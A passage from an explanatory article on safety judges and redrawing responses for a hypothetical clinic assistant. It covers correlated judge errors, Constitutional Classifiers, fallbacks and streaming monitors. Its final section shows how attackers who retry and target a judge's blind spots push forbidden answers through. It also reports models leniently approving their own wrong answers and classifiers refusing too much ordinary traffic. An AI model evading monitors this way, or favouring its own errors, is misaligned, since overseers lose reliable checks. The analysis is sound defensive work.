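Suppose the clinic adds a second judge that also misses 10% of unsafe responses. With a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues found for the three leading models on RewardBench, the pair would still miss 6%. A much weaker judge that missed 35%, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the first judge's, would lower the pair's miss rate to 4.5%. If the weak judge also rejected 35% of safe responses, the clinic would need more draws, but it might accept that to let fewer unsafe responses through. These correlations cover all errors in a choice between two responses, so the clinic would have to measure how often its own judges miss the same unsafe responses.

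Measured correlations can also overstate how alike judges are. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among ten less accurate judges hardly changed. A few wrong labels could matter more for judges that are right over 90% of the time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies seven defences around one model, lists other possible explanations for correlated failures, including requests that are difficult for every defence and the use of the same grader in every test. The explanation matters less to the clinic than the result, because a response that is hard for every judge gets past all of them whether or not the judges are alike.

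### When more votes do harm

A majority vote amplifies the judgments most judges share, including their mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, each assessed by eight language model judges. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. If the judges had been independent and each had accepted half of the wrong answers, roughly the average rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

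Iyengar also gives the exact condition under which extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, once the system may draw as often as it likes. Let a₁ and b₁ be the error rates of a single verdict, and aₖ and bₖ those of a majority of k verdicts, with k odd. More votes do harm when

bₖ/b₁ > (1 − aₖ)/(1 − a₁)

In words, the vote must increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than it increases the acceptance of correct ones.

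In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are plausible, and a judge accepts each of these with 75% probability. It accepts each of the other wrong answers with 5% probability. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote of a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every plausible one. Suppose also that all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers and reject the rest, so voting changes nothing for correct answers. If 40% of the model's answers are correct, voting lowers the correct share of accepted answers from 56% to 50%.

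The result reverses if each correct answer convinces 60% of judges. The panel then accepts every correct answer, while a single judge accepts only 60% of them. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 46% to 53%. A patient might still be worse off with the panel, because with a single draw and a harmless fallback, the leak probability depends only on pb, and the panel raises b from 47% to 60%.

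On the MATH-500 data, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, in relative terms. The condition held for 61% of the problems, but the effects were small and success rates hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four draws and by 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates would have overestimated these gains, at 3.7 and 10 points, because it ignores how error rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

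Requiring unanimity can never raise b, because an extra judge can only turn acceptances into rejections. It can still increase the proportion of unsafe answers among those accepted, if the new judge rejects safe responses at a higher rate than unsafe ones. The clinic could check for this by comparing the two rates on responses its present judge accepts.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

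The judge can also share blind spots with the model that writes the responses. Lu and colleagues found that as models got better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after training for reasoning, the training made the models better at solving problems and also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

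Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found the same tendency in medicine. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. To separate leniency towards oneself from general leniency, Jin and colleagues had every model judge every other model's wrong answers without knowing who wrote them. All six favoured their own. After adjusting for lenient judges and for models whose errors were unusually convincing, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. With similar ratios, a judge that misses 10% of other models' unsafe responses would miss between 20% and 49% of its own.

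Even when a model judging its own work solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it reached the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model answers the question again and identifies the smallest visible difference between the two answers. In a new conversation, with both answers hidden, it examines the image for that detail alone and records what it sees. It then decides which answer the observation supports, and withdraws its approval if that isn't the original answer. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the answer. The clinic could adapt the check to text by having the judge identify the claim the advice depends on, such as a maximum dose, and look it up before rereading the response. In an early version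 of the check, the model withdrew approval from 12% of the correct answers it had accepted and 24% of the wrong ones. Drawing a new response would fix most of those false alarms.

A judge can miss errors even when it is a different model from the one it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step, tested three leading models of the time on their own and one another's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but all three found errors more easily in the work of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, than in the work of the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost everything and could not identify the stronger models' errors. A small, cheap judge from another family may be very independent of a strong model but unable to follow its reasoning.

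### A cheap judge first

Running several judges takes more compute than running one, and a cascade reduces the amount needed. A judge that needs little compute screens every response, and the system delivers the responses that this judge does not flag. A second judge that needs more compute checks only the flagged responses and makes the final decision on them.

A response is rejected only if both judges object, so a cascade is the opposite of unanimity. If the errors are independent, its error rates are

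a = a₁a₂

b = b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂

where the subscript 1 stands for the cheap judge and 2 for the costly one. The miss rate cannot be lower than b₁, because the costly judge never sees what the cheap one fails to flag. Developers therefore set the cheap judge to flag generously. Its false alarms cause no refusals by themselves, since the costly judge can overrule them.

If the clinic added a cheap judge with a₁ = 10% and b₁ = 2% to its present judge, the two arrangements would compare as follows for the ordinary prompt:

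| Arrangement | a | b | Responses the costly judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly judge alone | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Cascade | 0.5% | 11.8% | 12% |
| Both must accept | 14.5% | 0.2% | 88% |

The cascade avoids most runs of the costly judge and nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses slightly more bad outputs. With so few false alarms, the clinic can make the costly judge stricter. At a threshold of 0.95, that judge alone has a = 25% and b = 1.2%, and the cascade would have a = 2.5% and b = 3.2%. Both of the cascade's rates are lower than those of the costly judge alone at a threshold of 0.9.

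Shared errors affect a cascade differently from a unanimous vote. If the two judges miss the same unsafe responses, the cascade misses fewer in total than if they missed different ones. But shared false alarms make it reject more safe responses. The safe responses that the first judge flags are probably the ones that look most dangerous, so the second judge is likely to reject a larger share of them than its usual false alarm rate suggests.

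### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* uses an input classifier and an output classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and either one can block the exchange. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The output classifier estimates at every token whether the whole response will be harmful.

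The researchers measured what each layer added, using a sample of queries from people they had paid to attack the system. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that had got past the input classifier. The combined system's error rate depends on this conditional miss rate, which may be much higher than the output classifier's miss rate on attacks in general.

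The paper's best-known results come from different versions of the system. In the main human test, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one approach that would work on ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

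The 0.38% figure for added refusals comes from a later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons alone. This version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on kinds of attack absent from its training, it blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The human testers never attacked this version, so their results do not show how well it would have withstood them.

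### The staged successor

In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The first used a pair of input and output classifiers like the one in the earlier paper. The second replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each response together with the conversation that led to it, because some harmful responses look harmless out of context. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. The third put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier as a first stage. The fourth, the production design, replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to activations the model has already computed.

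| Design | Computing cost, input–output pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but staging accounts for only part of this saving. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and a factor of three of that came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage, which processed all traffic, used 77% of the remaining compute. The probe removed nearly all of that 77% and sent only 5.5% of traffic onward. Together, these changes reduced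 compute a further eightfold.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. However, their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the exchange classifier's rate was 0.038% without a cascade. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore seems to come from changes other than the cascade.

The weighted score for flagged exchanges gives the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, so the second stage does not simply overrule the first. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. For the clinic,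 a second judge that works in a different way might likewise help more than another language model with a similar prompt.

The differences in vulnerability rates are less certain than they look in the table. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in 198,000 against the production design. If the production design were no better than the older one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the target questions and payments changed partway through.

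No participant in the bounty programme found a universal bypass of the two-stage cascade, meaning a single approach that got the model to answer all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the programme did find such bypasses, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries therefore depends on who is searching and how hard, so a developer cannot use it as the miss rate b in the leak formula.

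## When to stop drawing, what to return and what it costs

The clinic needs a rule for when to stop drawing, however good its judge is. The simplest rule is a fixed cap on retries, but it makes no use of what the clinic can learn about the prompt from the rejections.

### What a rejection reveals about the prompt

The clinic's judge rejects 6.7% of responses to an ordinary prompt and 85.75% of responses to the hard one. A rejection is therefore 12.8 times as likely if the prompt is hard, and by Bayes' rule each rejection multiplies the odds that it is hard by 12.8. Hard prompts are 1% of requests, so the odds start at 1 to 99:

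odds that the prompt is hard after k rejections = 12.8ᵏ/99

This formula gives the probabilities in the earlier table: 11% after one rejection, 62% after two and 95% after three.

A rejection by a stricter judge is weaker evidence that the prompt is hard. At the threshold of 0.95, the judge rejects 26% of responses to ordinary prompts and 95% of responses to the hard one, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by only 3.6. After three rejections, the probability is 32%.

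This evidence appears only if the judge catches some of the model's mistakes. If the judge also treats the outdated dose as correct, it accepts the first response and the clinic gets no warning.

### When another draw is worth making

Let G be the good that a safe answer does compared with the fallback, H the harm that an unsafe answer does compared with the fallback, and d the cost of one more draw, including the patient's wait. Another draw is worthwhile only if

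G × P(the draw delivers a safe answer) > H × P(the draw delivers an unsafe answer) + d

Both probabilities are averages over the two kinds of prompt. After two rejections, for example, the prompt is hard with probability 0.62. A third draw then delivers a safe answer with probability 0.38 × 0.931 + 0.62 × 0.0475, or about 0.38, and an unsafe one with probability 0.38 × 0.002 + 0.62 × 0.095, or about 0.06. That is 6.3 safe answers for each unsafe one. If d is negligible, the third draw is worthwhile only if an unsafe answer does less than 6.3 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

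| Draw | Safe answers per unsafe answer, threshold 0.8 | Safe answers per unsafe answer, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 2,070 |
| 2 | 66 | 1,130 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 430 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 135 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 41 |

If the clinic considers the harm of an unsafe answer to be 100 times the benefit of a safe one, it should draw only once at a threshold of 0.8 but up to four times at 0.95. Moving from the first policy to the second reduces the share of patients without an answer from 7.5% to 1.3%, and leaks from 0.29% to 0.075% of requests.

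The rule is based only on the next draw, but considering later draws would not change the decision. Each rejection makes the next draw less likely to produce a safe answer and more likely to produce an unsafe one, so if the next draw is not worthwhile, no later one will be.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure sequential testing. Abraham Wald developed its best-known form, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War, partly for inspecting munitions. After checking each item, an inspector updates the odds that the lot is bad, and stops when they rise above an upper limit or fall below a lower one. The clinic needs only the upper limit, because an acceptance ends the request. With the threshold at 0.8 and H at 100 times G, that limit is a 7% probability that the prompt is hard, and one rejection is enough to exceed it. With H at four times G, the limit is 74%, and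 exceeding it takes three rejections.

The clinic can apply the rule without modelling real prompts, which are more varied than the two kinds in the example. It can have pharmacists label accepted answers as safe or unsafe, then count how many of each were accepted on each draw. In the example, about 52 of every 10,000 requests get their answer on the third draw, so a few days of traffic might be enough for a rough estimate.

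### What to return when nothing passes

A fixed text is the most predictable fallback. The clinic can write it once and have a pharmacist approve it. Including a phone number and a list of symptoms that need urgent care makes it more useful than a bare refusal. However, a patient who mentions signs of bleeding gets the same text as everyone else.

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reliability of fixed texts and new draws. Its system inspects a model's first response. If the model has answered a request that appears harmful, the system substitutes a fixed refusal, which always takes effect. If the model has refused a request that appears harmless, the system asks it to try again with extra guidance, but the model may refuse again. On one test set, fixed refusals raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 50% to 94%. With Qwen3-4B, the system asked for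 new answers to 42% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, yet refusals fell only from 55% to 46%, so most of the second attempts were apparently refusals too.

Switching to another model can help if it has learned information the first one hasn't. Suppose a newer model has learned the current dose and answers the clinic's hard prompt unsafely only 10% of the time. With one draw from it, checked by the same judge, the patient gets an answer 86.5% of the time, including the 1% of the time when the answer is unsafe. If the newer model learned the old dose, as the first one did, switching to it is no better than drawing again from the first.

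Different models often fail on the same prompts. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, and that both models almost always failed on 38 of the 128 problems. Drawing from both models instead of one raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points. The gain would have been about 5 points if the models had failed independently.

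A pharmacist is the best fallback for the hard prompt, and retries make this practical because they send her few questions the assistant can handle. With a single draw, about 749 of every 10,000 requests would go to her, and only 11% would be hard. With three draws, 66 would go to her, and 95% would be hard.

Several published algorithms instead return a response that the judge has rejected. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which checks mathematical reasoning one step at a time, lists four options for when every attempt at a step fails: stop with a default such as "I don't know", continue with the highest-scoring rejected step, redo the previous step, or start again from scratch. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), which filters a robot's planned movements, executes one of the first rejected plans so that the robot never stalls.

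Doing nothing may cause harm when a robot is in motion, but the clinic can safely return no answer. The probability that a rejected response is unsafe is p(1 − b)/r, which is 0.018/0.067, or 27%, for the ordinary prompt and 0.855/0.8575, or 99.7%, for the hard prompt. If the clinic drew once and delivered the response whatever the verdict, the judge would have no effect, and 2.9% of requests would end in an unsafe answer. With three draws and the last rejected response as the fallback, the figure would be 1.1%, compared with 0.46% if the fallback were harmless. On the hard prompt, the corresponding figures would be 87% and 25%.

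Choosing the best of the rejected responses would hardly help, because when the judge rejects three responses to the hard prompt, all three are unsafe 99.1% of the time.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested a similar choice with AI agents that revise their own programs. When every proposed revision failed its tests, one version kept running the current program, even if that program had failed too. Another restored the original program, which was known to work. Both versions received identical proposals and test results, but whenever all the proposals failed, the first kept running unsafe code and the second did not. With complete testing, every remaining safety failure occurred when no proposal had passed, so better detection could not have prevented them.

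The algorithm in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) discards every response below a safety threshold and, if none remain, returns a preset safe fallback, such as declining to answer. The robot filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses its fallback only when it predicts that every candidate plan is unsafe and that the fallback would cause fewer safety violations.

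### The price of a draw and the length of the wait

Aksu's formula, (1 − rᴺ)/s, gives an average of 1.07 draws for the ordinary prompt and 3.8 for the hard one with a cap of five. The average over all the clinic's requests is 1.10, so allowing retries increases draws by only 10%. Hard prompts are 1% of requests but account for 28% of the retries.

The judge usually adds little overhead to a draw. In tests reported in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), running a separate guard model alongside Llama-3.1-8B added about 1–8% overhead per request, depending on the guard.

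Suppose one draw, including its check, costs the clinic one cent and a call with a pharmacist costs $5 (both prices are invented). The daily totals for 10,000 requests would be as follows.

| Retry cap N | Draws | Cost of draws | Calls to a pharmacist | Cost of calls | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $100 | 749 | $3,745 | 29 |
| 2 | 10,749 | $107 | 118 | $590 | 39 |
| 3 | 10,867 | $109 | 66 | $330 | 46 |
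| 5 | 10,987 | $110 | 46 | $230 | 57 |

At these prices, computing costs too little to justify limiting the number of draws. A manager who looked only at costs would raise the cap from three to five, which saves about $100 a day in pharmacists' time but gives 11 more patients a dangerous answer.

Waiting time is a stronger reason to stop early. Suppose a response takes eight seconds to write and one second to judge, and the system draws up to five responses, one after another. The average wait is 9.6 seconds for a patient with an ordinary question and 34 seconds for a patient with the hard question. Of the patients with the hard question, 46% wait 45 seconds and then receive the fallback.

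The system could instead make all five draws at once, and everyone would wait about nine seconds. That would take 50,000 draws a day instead of 10,987 and cost $500. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that writing several responses at once can be much faster than writing them in turn, but only if the hardware has spare capacity. A busy service usually doesn't, so parallel draws for one user may slow down everyone else.

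A mixed schedule gets most of the benefit of both. The clinic could draw one response and, if the judge rejects it, draw two more at once. The longest wait would be 18 seconds instead of 27 with three successive draws, and the average number of draws would rise only from 1.09 to 1.15.

Drawing responses in parallel can also change which answers patients receive. If the system delivers whichever passing response finishes first, it will favour short ones, which may leave out warnings. The clinic can avoid this by numbering the draws in advance and delivering the lowest-numbered one that passes.

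*Detecting Is Not Choosing* reports running times for its robot filter, which tests plans in a simulator. The filter took 0.3–0.4 seconds on average when the robot's first plan passed, and 5–8 seconds when that plan failed and it had to examine alternatives. Each plan covers only a quarter of a second of movement, so the filter was too slow for real-time use on that hardware even when the first plan passed.

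### Holding a response back or streaming it

Most chatbots stream their answers, so the user starts reading almost immediately. The clinic's patients wait at least nine seconds because the assistant holds each response back for the judge. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a service whose judge needs the complete response must either delay the answer or show harmful text and then withdraw it. The paper proposes a monitor that reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

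*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a monitor trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a response are, so that the response can be stopped before the harmful part. Many earlier monitors were trained to find the point at which a response has become unsafe. The smallest version of the new monitor, with about a billion parameters, missed 3.5% of the unsafe responses in a streaming test.

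If a streamed answer begins "An occasional ibuprofen is fine" and then stops, the harm may already be done, and a second answer that contradicts it could confuse the patient. As a compromise, the clinic could check and release the response one paragraph at a time. The patient would start reading sooner, and the system could still redraw a rejected paragraph. But it couldn't change a paragraph it had already released, so any warning would have to appear in the same paragraph as the advice it qualifies.

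### Checking a response before it is finished

If the judge can detect a bad response early, the system does not have to finish generating it. Suppose the outdated dose always appears in the first quarter of a response to the hard prompt, so the system generates only a quarter of each rejected response. With a cap of five draws, the average amount of text generated for the hard prompt falls from the equivalent of 3.8 complete responses to 1.3. Stopping every rejected response at the same point would reduce the text generated across all traffic by only about 7%, because most responses pass on the first draw.

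The savings are larger for systems that always draw many responses. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores partial responses and abandons those that seem unlikely to be chosen. In its illustrated example, stopping the weaker responses at the best moment would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but that moment was known only afterwards. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that short fragments also use less memory, so the hardware can start more of them at once.

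Botta and colleagues show how much generation early checks can avoid in principle. Suppose a model writes strings of D random binary digits, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. A complete string passes with probability 1/2ᴰ, so if the judge checks only complete strings, the model writes 2ᴰ × D digits on average to get an acceptable one. If a perfect judge checks each digit as it is written and the model redraws only the rejected digits, the average falls to 2D, because half of the digits are rejected. For D = 20, this is 40 digits instead of about 21 million.

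Checking piece by piece also changes the distribution of accepted responses. Botta and colleagues give the example of binary strings that must contain at least one zero. Seven three-digit strings qualify, and redrawing whole strings produces each with probability 1/7. If the judge instead checks each digit, it accepts 11 as an opening, because a zero can still follow, and then rejects any last digit except zero. The string 110 now has probability 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/8. In general, this method keeps openings that would usually have led to a rejected response and corrects them at the end. For the clinic, that could mean more answers that begin by approving ibuprofen and add a qualification only at the end.

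A checker that reads a response at many points has many chances to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it would interrupt 64% of safe responses. The filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* avoids this build-up by treating the whole response as one sequential test. It relies on Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that never falls below zero and whose expected next value always equals its current value. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches m times its starting value is at most 1/m, however often it is checked.

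If the estimates are exact, the odds of an unsafe ending behave this way among responses that end safely. For the warfarin question, the odds would have to rise 49-fold to pass 1 to 1, which explains the earlier 2% limit on interruptions.

### Going back further than the visible mistake

When a judge rejects a partial response, redrawing only the last few words may not be enough, because the error may have begun earlier. Botta and colleagues tested this with a small model that completed sequences of matching brackets. They chose openings after which the model had previously got the next token wrong. When the model continued from these openings, it completed 33% of them correctly. Erasing one token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%.

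In one experiment, CodeLlama, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 800 test cases for a simple function. A very small judge checked the model's internal activations after each token. When the judge predicted an error, the system replaced the last four tokens with the model's most probable ones and continued, up to four times per completion. The alternative was to generate several versions of each line and keep the one that scored highest.

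| Method | Tokens generated | Distinct correct test cases |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 38,231 | 66.0% |
| Backtracking | 39,443 | 71.4% |
| Best of 2 versions of each line | 39,364 | 68.4% |
| Best of 4 versions of each line | 65,496 | 62.3% |
| Best of 8 versions of each line | 122,933 | 55.9% |

Backtracking used a third as many tokens as choosing from eight versions and gave much better results. Backtracking's advantage over using no judge could be due to chance, since the results without a judge varied a lot over the five runs. Only distinct, correct test cases counted, so a method that kept choosing similar lines would have scored badly.

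Uscidda and colleagues report an even larger reduction. On 500 competition mathematics problems, their step-by-step method matched the best accuracy of beam search, which develops several partial solutions in parallel, with about a fiftieth of the tokens. However, they counted only the solver's tokens, and the judge was the larger model, with 7 billion parameters to the solver's 1 billion, so the reduction in total computing was probably smaller.

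The method also worked less well with stronger models. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, tested it on three reasoning models, and its average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a single attempt's. Their own method trains a small add-on that judges each of the model's reasoning steps, then redraws the steps the add-on rejects. This raised accuracy by 5.4–10.1 points and used 1.21–1.40 times as many tokens as a single attempt. Methods that wrote several complete solutions used 4.47–8.27 times as many tokens as a single attempt for comparable accuracy.

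Some of that improvement may have little to do with the judge's skill. Rejecting steps at random raised the accuracy of one of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, from 56.7% to 60.3%, though it did not help the other two. When every attempt at a step fails, this method continues with the highest-scoring one. In mathematics a later step may correct the error, but a medical assistant should stop and use its fallback.

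### Dividing a limited number of draws among requests

A service with limited compute has to decide which requests should get more draws. Iyengar's planner uses the pilot-based forecasts described earlier to predict each plan's success rate, then picks the best plan within the budget. A plan specifies which models to use, how many responses to draw from each, and how many checks to run or how strict to make them.

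In tests on new tasks, the best version of the planner fell 0.02–0.8 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. On one set of mathematics problems, the planner's largest error in predicting a plan's success rate averaged 11.1 points, but the plans it chose were only 0.54 points below the best. Most of the error affected all plans alike, so it hardly changed their ranking.

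Stopping at the first accepted response matched the success rate of a fixed number of draws and cost 5–25% less. Giving the saved draws to unsolved tasks then raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. A more elaborate version, which updated its estimates for each task after every rejection, did not do significantly better overall.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines the common practice of giving harder problems more attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability g, the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is g(1 − g)ᵏ. After four attempts, a fifth adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of success when g is 20%, but only 1 point when g is 1% and almost nothing when g is 90%. Extra attempts therefore help most on problems of medium difficulty. On problem sets that a model mostly failed, the best published rule for favouring hard problems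 achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement over giving every problem the same number of attempts, even when given the true success rates.

If a judge checks each attempt, every failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt at that problem will succeed. The best policy is then to try the unsolved problem with the highest current estimate. When nothing distinguishes the problems in advance, this means giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. To do better, the system needs outside information. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems, and the share that a weak model solved rose from 14% to 27% with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Difficulty ratings that strong language models made from the problems' text helped very little.

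A false alarm rate of 20% in the judge did little harm, but a miss rate of 5% removed nearly all of the benefit, because the judge soon accepted wrong answers to most of the hopeless problems and the system stopped working on them. Bae counted those wrong answers only as unsolved problems, but in a clinic they could injure patients, which strengthens the case for giving up early.

Bae's results come from mathematics, code and formal proofs, and he makes no claim about new questions from users. But patients ask many of the same questions, so the clinic could use its own records in a similar way. Suppose it finds that 30% of questions about a particular drug are hard. At the threshold of 0.8, even the first draw would give only 22 safe answers for each unsafe one. If an unsafe answer does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the clinic should send those questions straight to a pharmacist.

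## What changes when users try to defeat the filter

The clinic measured its error rates on ordinary traffic from patients who want correct answers. Some users of a public assistant want forbidden answers and choose their prompts to get them. If someone wants the clinic's assistant to explain how to misuse a prescription sedative, the measured error rates are a poor guide to that person's chances of getting an answer.

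### Why average error rates stop applying

On ordinary traffic, 2.9% of the model's responses are unsafe, because most patients ask questions that it answers well. An attacker looks for prompts that nearly always produce the forbidden answer, which raises p, the probability of an unsafe response, close to 1. Attackers also look for the judge's weak spots. A miss rate of 10% is an average, and the judge may miss half or more of some kinds of unsafe response. Honest patients trigger those kinds only by chance, but an attacker who finds one can keep using it. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work, so a measured miss rate goes out of date.

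When p = 1, every response the judge accepts is unsafe. The pass rate s then equals b, and the leak probability becomes

1 − (1 − b)ᴺ

Over M independent requests, the attacker gets MN draws, and the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − b)ᴹᴺ.

| Miss rate b | One request, N = 1 | One request, N = 5 | One request, N = 10 | 1,000 requests, N = 1 | 1,000 requests, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
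| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 63% | 99% |

Redraws therefore reduce the number of requests an attacker needs. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing a leak (b = 0.1%), the first leak takes 1,000 draws on average. That is 1,000 requests when the system allows one draw per request (N = 1) and about 200 when it allows five (N = 5).

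A miss rate that looks low on single attempts can still be far too high when users retry. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for two of OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. The tests did not account for users who reword a prompt and try again, which OpenAI left to human oversight. If each rewording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, a user would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts.

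Retries with a stricter threshold can still protect the clinic better than a single draw with a looser one. If the judge's miss rates are the same on the attacker's prompts as on ordinary ones, a request with p = 1 in the earlier comparison leaks 27% of the time with a single draw at 0.5 and 3.6% of the time with up to three draws at 0.95.

All these figures assume that the judge misses each unsafe response independently and with the same probability. At the opposite extreme, suppose it misses every unsafe response to one prompt in 1,000 and catches all the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.1%, and 1,000 different prompts still give a 63% chance of at least one leak. But the chance stays at 63% when N = 5, because a new response to the same prompt gets the same verdict. Sending a single prompt 1,000 times succeeds only if it is one of the prompts for which the judge misses unsafe responses.

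The consequences of a first leak are much worse if the judge's misses are fully correlated across repeats of the same prompt, because the attacker then has a prompt that works every time and can pass it on to others. With independent misses, the next request would be no more likely to succeed than the first.

Real judges probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If a judge misses 10% of unsafe responses to one prompt in 100 and none to the others, the chance of a leak across 1,000 different prompts is 63% at N = 1 and 98% at N = 5. The average miss rate is 0.1% in all three cases, so the clinic cannot use it to tell them apart. It would have to draw many responses to each test prompt and check whether the misses cluster on certain prompts.

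### What factories do with resubmitted lots

A supplier whose lot fails inspection may ask the buyer to inspect it again. If nobody has changed the lot, a second inspection gives the same goods another chance to pass. Rao, Jilani and Rao (2020), in *Group Acceptance Sampling Plans for Resubmitted Lots*, give the probability that a lot eventually passes as

1 − (1 − L)ʷ

where L is the probability that it passes one inspection and w is the number of inspections allowed. This has the same form as the attacker's formula. For the earlier plan, which samples 50 items and tolerates one defect, the results are as follows.

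| True defect rate | One inspection | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 28% | 48% | 63% |
| 8% | 8% | 16% | 23% |

Good lots now almost always pass, but most lots that are 5% defective also pass. The plan also rests on a stated assumption that the producer is honest and will not deliberately exploit the extra inspections, but attackers do deliberately exploit them.

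The statistical remedy is to fix the total risk first and make each inspection stricter. If the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad lot, is to stay at 5%, each inspection may accept a bad lot at most 2.5% of the time when there are two inspections and 1.7% when there are three. Darmawan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative Quality Determination by Integrating Process Incapability Index into Variable Sampling Plan Design*, calculate plans of this kind using an index that rises as quality gets worse. In one case, the index must be at most 0.7146 for a lot to pass when two inspections are allowed, and at most 0.6695 when three are allowed. The sample for each inspection is still 25–50% smaller than in a single-inspection plan. Likewise, if the clinic wants no more than 1% of attack requests to leak, it needs a miss rate of 1% with one draw but 0.33% with three.

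Some buyers also require a reason to expect a different result before a failed lot is retested. *MIL-PRF-19500P*, a superseded American military specification for semiconductors, lets a manufacturer resubmit a failed lot once. The manufacturer must first analyse every failed device, show that screening can remove the defect, and rescreen the whole lot. The second sample is twice as large and must contain no failures. Lots that fail certain tests, such as the one for the strength of the internal wire bonds, cannot be resubmitted.

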